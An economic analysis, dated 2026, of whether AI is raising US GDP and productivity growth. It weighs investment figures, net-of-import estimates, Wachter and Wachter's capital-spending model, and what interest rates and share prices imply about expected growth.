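US GDP grew 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Growth was similar, at 4.4 percent, when measured by the incomes people and firms earned, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Over the latest four quarters, however, GDP growth averaged only 2.3 percent.

Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose by 3.7 percent and hours worked by only 0.1 percent. That estimate predates the upward revision to GDP, so it may also be revised up. Compared with a year earlier, productivity was up by 2.8 percent in the first quarter, 2.2 percent in the second (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026) and 2.1 percent in the third. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

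Economists disagree about how much of this improvement comes from AI. When productivity growth reached 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, ColoradoBiz reported that economists credited AI investment with raising output while firms hired fewer people. But quarterly growth rates swing widely, and data from The Productivity Institute show that productivity in that quarter was only 1.9 percent higher than a year before.

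The timing also counts against AI as the main cause. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* dates the faster productivity growth to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just been released. Quartz notes that productivity growth since 2019 only matches the average since 1947, so 2007–2019 may have been unusually slow. AI could still account for part of the extra 0.7 points a year, but even all of it would be less than a tenth of the 8 extra points needed for 10 percent GDP growth.

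The effect of AI on spending is clearer. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that in the first GDP estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and software investment at 9.6 percent. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI makes anyone more productive. Chip imports offset part of the gain. The economist Andrew Husby told Bloomberg that AI was "not the only thing driving economic growth", and consumer spending also grew at a rate of 4.2 percent in the revised figures, partly because households were saving less.

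### Which indicators would move first

The table lists the indicators in the order they are likely to move, earliest first. Any such ranking is a judgement, because nobody has seen an AI growth surge.

| Indicator | Likely timing | Risk of a false alarm | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates | Years ahead, if investors foresee the surge | High | Government borrowing, central bank policy |
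| Information capital's share | Ahead, because firms must first buy the equipment | High | An investment boom that disappoints |
| Electricity generation | Ahead, as data centres open | High | Weather, electric cars, new factories |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Ahead, or early in the surge | Moderate | High profits during a shortage |
| Capital's share of income | Early in the surge | High | Housing, less competition between firms |
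| Labour productivity growth | During the surge | Moderate | Recovery from a recession |
| Output growth | During the surge | Moderate | Recovery, a spending boom, population growth |
| TFP growth | Later, because it also needs estimates of capital | Moderate | Recovery from a recession |

The indicators that could give the earliest warning are mostly the least reliable. Information equipment's share of all equipment has only recently returned to its level of the early 2000s, when heavy investment in computers did not lead to 10 percent growth. Output growth has also given false alarms. Between 2002 and 2024, it exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004 and 2021, and the Foundation for American Innovation attributes those increases to a housing boom and the recovery from the pandemic.

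Comparing indicators can rule out some of these explanations. A housing boom usually raises both employment and output, whereas AI workers would raise output without adding to human hours. A chip shortage can raise profits in electronics, but it should limit machine production. The most convincing early pattern would be a rising capital share along the electronics supply chain, rapid growth in machine production, and several quarters of unusually fast productivity growth across the economy with little change in hours worked. Productivity and hours in the third quarter of 2026 fit this pattern, but one quarter is not enough, and the capital share in electronics had not risen by July.

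## What do investment and asset prices say about expected growth?

Companies are investing in AI as though it will soon earn far more than it does now, but long-term interest rates give little sign that investors expect growth of 10 percent a year. The investment is easy to misinterpret because part of its effect on GDP comes from construction alone.

### What the building boom adds now

When a company builds a data centre, statisticians count the cost of the building, servers and software as investment. They then subtract imports when calculating GDP, because GDP counts only what a country produces. Suppose a US company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million, imports rise by $60 million and GDP rises by $40 million. If the company repeats this spending the next year, GDP stays at its higher level but the spending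 adds nothing to growth.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that investment in information technology added more than 1 percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting imported equipment. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. The paper puts the net contribution at about 20 percent of growth over the three quarters, although its rounded quarterly figures imply closer to 15 percent.

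The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a much higher figure, 1.3 points for the first half of 2025, and mentions no adjustment for imports. It adds that this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts of AI's effect on GDP. That conclusion doesn't follow, because those forecasts concern AI's effect on output over a decade or so, and construction would raise GDP for a time even if nobody used the finished data centres.

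Estimates also differ because no official category covers AI investment alone. Rubinton and Patro, at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, count research and development and data-centre construction as well as equipment and software. According to Gizmodo, they attributed 39 percent of growth in the third quarter of 2025 to these categories. The economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half of 2025 to information equipment and software, while Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution for the year at "basically zero". Such percentages can mislead when growth is slow. The economy grew at an average rate of 1.6 percent in the first half, so Furman's 92 percent was about 1.5 percentage points.

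Soto, Thieu and Allen, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimate AI's contribution to GDP in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), using a method that others can repeat with public data. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts, but these categories also include ordinary office computers and power lines that serve other customers. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results for two quarters, and Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* gives an estimate for the whole of 2025.

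| Points added to annual US growth | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 (Carpinelli and colleagues) | Over 1 | 0.3 |
| First half of 2025 (White House) | 1.3 | – |
| All of 2025 (Morningstar) | – | 0.4 |
| October–December 2025 (Soto and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| January–March 2026 (Soto and colleagues) | 1.18 | 0.73 |

Investment alone could hardly raise GDP growth to 10 percent. For it to add 8 percentage points, yearly spending on American-made buildings, equipment and software would have to rise by about $2.5 trillion in one year, and by even more the next year to keep growth that high.

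### The bet on later output

Data centres can add to GDP again once they start selling computing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 leading AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a rack in constant use pays for itself within about a year. But many of the customers are AI companies that pay partly with investors' money, so full data centres are not proof that AI is raising output elsewhere. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* reports that total factor productivity has grown by 1.11 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared, slightly below its historical average of 1.23 percent.

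Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to become to justify the spending on it. They add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which pay for most AI data centres.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billions | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 figure equals 2.4 percent of US GDP, though some of the spending takes place abroad. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s.

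A firm that expects only to break even on its last dollar of investment will, in their model, triple its equipment if productivity triples. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced old equipment, the firms then owned about $620 billion of it. Let m be the factor by which productivity rises. Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is then:

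620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m] = 2,452

The first term in the brackets covers replacing a quarter of the old equipment, the second covers expanding the stock to its new size, and the third covers replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years. Solving the equation gives m = 2.7. Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion comes from the 2026 and 2027 figures. If 2027 spending only matched the 2026 forecast, m would be 2.4.

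These firms also spend on warehouses and offices. If only half of the 2022 spending was for AI and the other half stayed constant, m would be 4.4. But the AI sector would have started at half the size, so the effect on GDP would be the same.

The AI sector starts at 3.1 percent of output, so multiplying its output by 2.7 raises GDP by about 5 percent (3.1 × 1.7). Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and the same again in 2030.

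| Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP by about 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The paper's abstract, results table and conclusion all put the extra GDP in the top case at 58 percent, which fits the arithmetic. Its introduction gives about 40 percent, which may be a mix-up with AI's 39 percent share of output.

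In the top case, the two later jumps raise output by half. If they took four years, they would add about 11 percentage points a year to growth, pushing total growth above 10 percent. But the 25 percent chance of this case comes from the assumed coin tosses. The investment data support only the first jump, which adds 0.8 points a year.

The model also adds AI output to the rest of the economy's output as if the price of AI never fell. Customers might pay the same price per unit for 2.7 times as much AI, but they are much less likely to for 20 times as much, especially if other tasks start to limit production.

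Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate growth after 2030. The return on shares is roughly the dividend yield plus the growth rate of dividends. They assume investors require a return of about 8 percent a year after inflation, and the dividend yield was 1.06 percent in May 2026, so dividends must grow by about 7 percent a year. They treat this as the AI sector's expected growth rate, which GDP growth would approach only as AI came to dominate the economy. If there are no further jumps by 2030, they expect AI to add 30 percent to GDP by 2050, or about 1 percentage point of growth a year.

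The 7 percent estimate is probably too high. If investors required a 6 percent return instead of 8, the same share prices would imply dividend growth of 5 percent. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits.

All these estimates depend on the firms being right, because investment reflects only what managers believe. In the late 1990s, telecoms managers laid far more optical fibre than customers wanted. If AI managers are making the same mistake, the productivity gain is smaller than 2.7-fold, and the firms will cut investment and may default on their debts. Anthropic and OpenAI together earn only about $118 billion a year, and revenue would still have to grow a lot to justify the investment.

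The firms may also be racing one another. If each builds enough to serve most of the market, their combined spending overstates what any of them expects from AI as a whole. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each firm as if it expected to be the only survivor. The required gain ranged from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so even firms in a race must be optimistic about the technology. But if some firms fail, less equipment stays in use and GDP rises by less. Spending could also understate expectations, since cautious managers, or firms trying to keep prices high, would invest too little.

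### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. If most people expect this, lenders can charge more, so the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) goes up.

The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, gives the size of the effect. A person can spend a dollar now, or lend it and spend 1 + r dollars next year. If the person's consumption grows at a rate g, an extra dollar will be worth less to them next year, because people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Its value falls by a factor of (1 + g)^θ. People also prefer to have things sooner, at a rate ρ. Spending and lending are equally attractive when:

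1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ

For small rates, this is approximately:

r = ρ + θ × g

If θ is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. An increase in growth from 2 to 10 percent would then raise the real interest rate by about 8 percentage points. If θ is 2, the rise is about 16 points.

A 30-year interest rate would rise by less if the boom were short or uncertain. The table applies the Ramsey rule to a case in which consumption per person might grow by 10 percent a year for one of the next three decades and otherwise grows by 2 percent a year.

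| Chance of the boom, according to investors | Rise in 30-year real rate if θ = 1 | Rise if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 25% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 1.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 100% | 2.6 points | 5.4 points |

A 50 percent chance of a boom raises the interest rate by less than half as much as a certain boom would. People value savings most if the boom never comes, so that outcome has the most influence on what they will pay for a bond.

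Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked government bonds, whose payments rise with prices, from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When real rates were higher, growth over the next 10 to 20 years tended to be faster. They found a similar link when they used inflation forecasts to calculate real rates in 89 countries. The bond data cover only a few decades, and the growth periods overlap, so the data contain few independent cases. They also include no case of growth near 10 percent in a frontier economy.

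Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people would not save for a future they did not expect to see. A sharp rise would therefore not show whether investors expected a boom or a disaster. In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

Rates have risen since then. The 30-year real rate was 1.6 percent in May 2023, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), while Wachter and Wachter give a 30-year inflation-linked yield of 2.7 percent for May 2026. The two figures come from different series, and government borrowing could explain much of the rise. The current level does not require an expected boom, since with ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, the rule gives 3 percent for an economy growing at 2 percent. Bond investors evidently do not consider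 a decade of 10 percent growth nearly certain, but they could see a 10 or even 25 percent chance of it without moving rates noticeably.

### Why rates might fall instead

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

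In a simple model based on the same logic as the Ramsey rule, the average AI release lowered expected annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Thirty such releases would have lowered it by 1.5 points in three years, which is hard to believe. The average release could instead have made extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, seem less likely. Good news about AI would not naturally have either effect.

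Growth could also speed up while rates fall for other reasons, for example if the gains go to few people. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that good news about AI can shift wealth to people who own risky assets such as shares, while the households whose saving sets bond prices expect to consume less. The winners may also put most of their gains into safe bonds.

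*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. This would make sense if investors expected the gains from downloadable models to be more widely shared, though other explanations are possible.

Uncertainty can also hold rates down, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. In Wachter and Wachter's calculation, with fairly cautious investors, the real rate rises by only about half a percentage point even when AI makes up the whole economy and its expected growth is near 7 percent. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which they estimate could lower US yields by another 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points.

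Because many forces push interest rates in different directions, low rates are weaker evidence against a boom than the Ramsey rule alone suggests. Bond market reactions to model releases suggest that investors pay attention to AI, but they don't show how much growth investors expect from it.

### The fall in AI shares

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth raises future profits but also raises interest rates, which makes those profits worth less today. Share prices also depend on which companies win and how much of the gain they keep rather than pass on to customers.

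A fall in AI shares, such as the steep one in autumn 2026, does not necessarily mean that investors doubt the technology. They may be selling because borrowing has become harder or because they expect new limits on building data centres.

Even a large fall in share prices may reflect a small change in expectations. If shares with a dividend yield of 1.06 percent lost a quarter of their value and dividends stayed the same, the yield would rise to 1.41 percent. The whole fall would occur if investors expected annual dividend growth to be 0.35 percentage points lower, or wanted a return 0.35 points higher. Share prices therefore swing too widely for us to tell from them whether investors have changed their minds about 10 percent growth.

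A fall in share prices can also slow growth directly, because people spend less when they feel poorer. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if US household wealth stopped growing for a year, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 share index in the second half of 2026 would cause this. GDP could then weaken in 2027 even if AI kept improving as fast as before.
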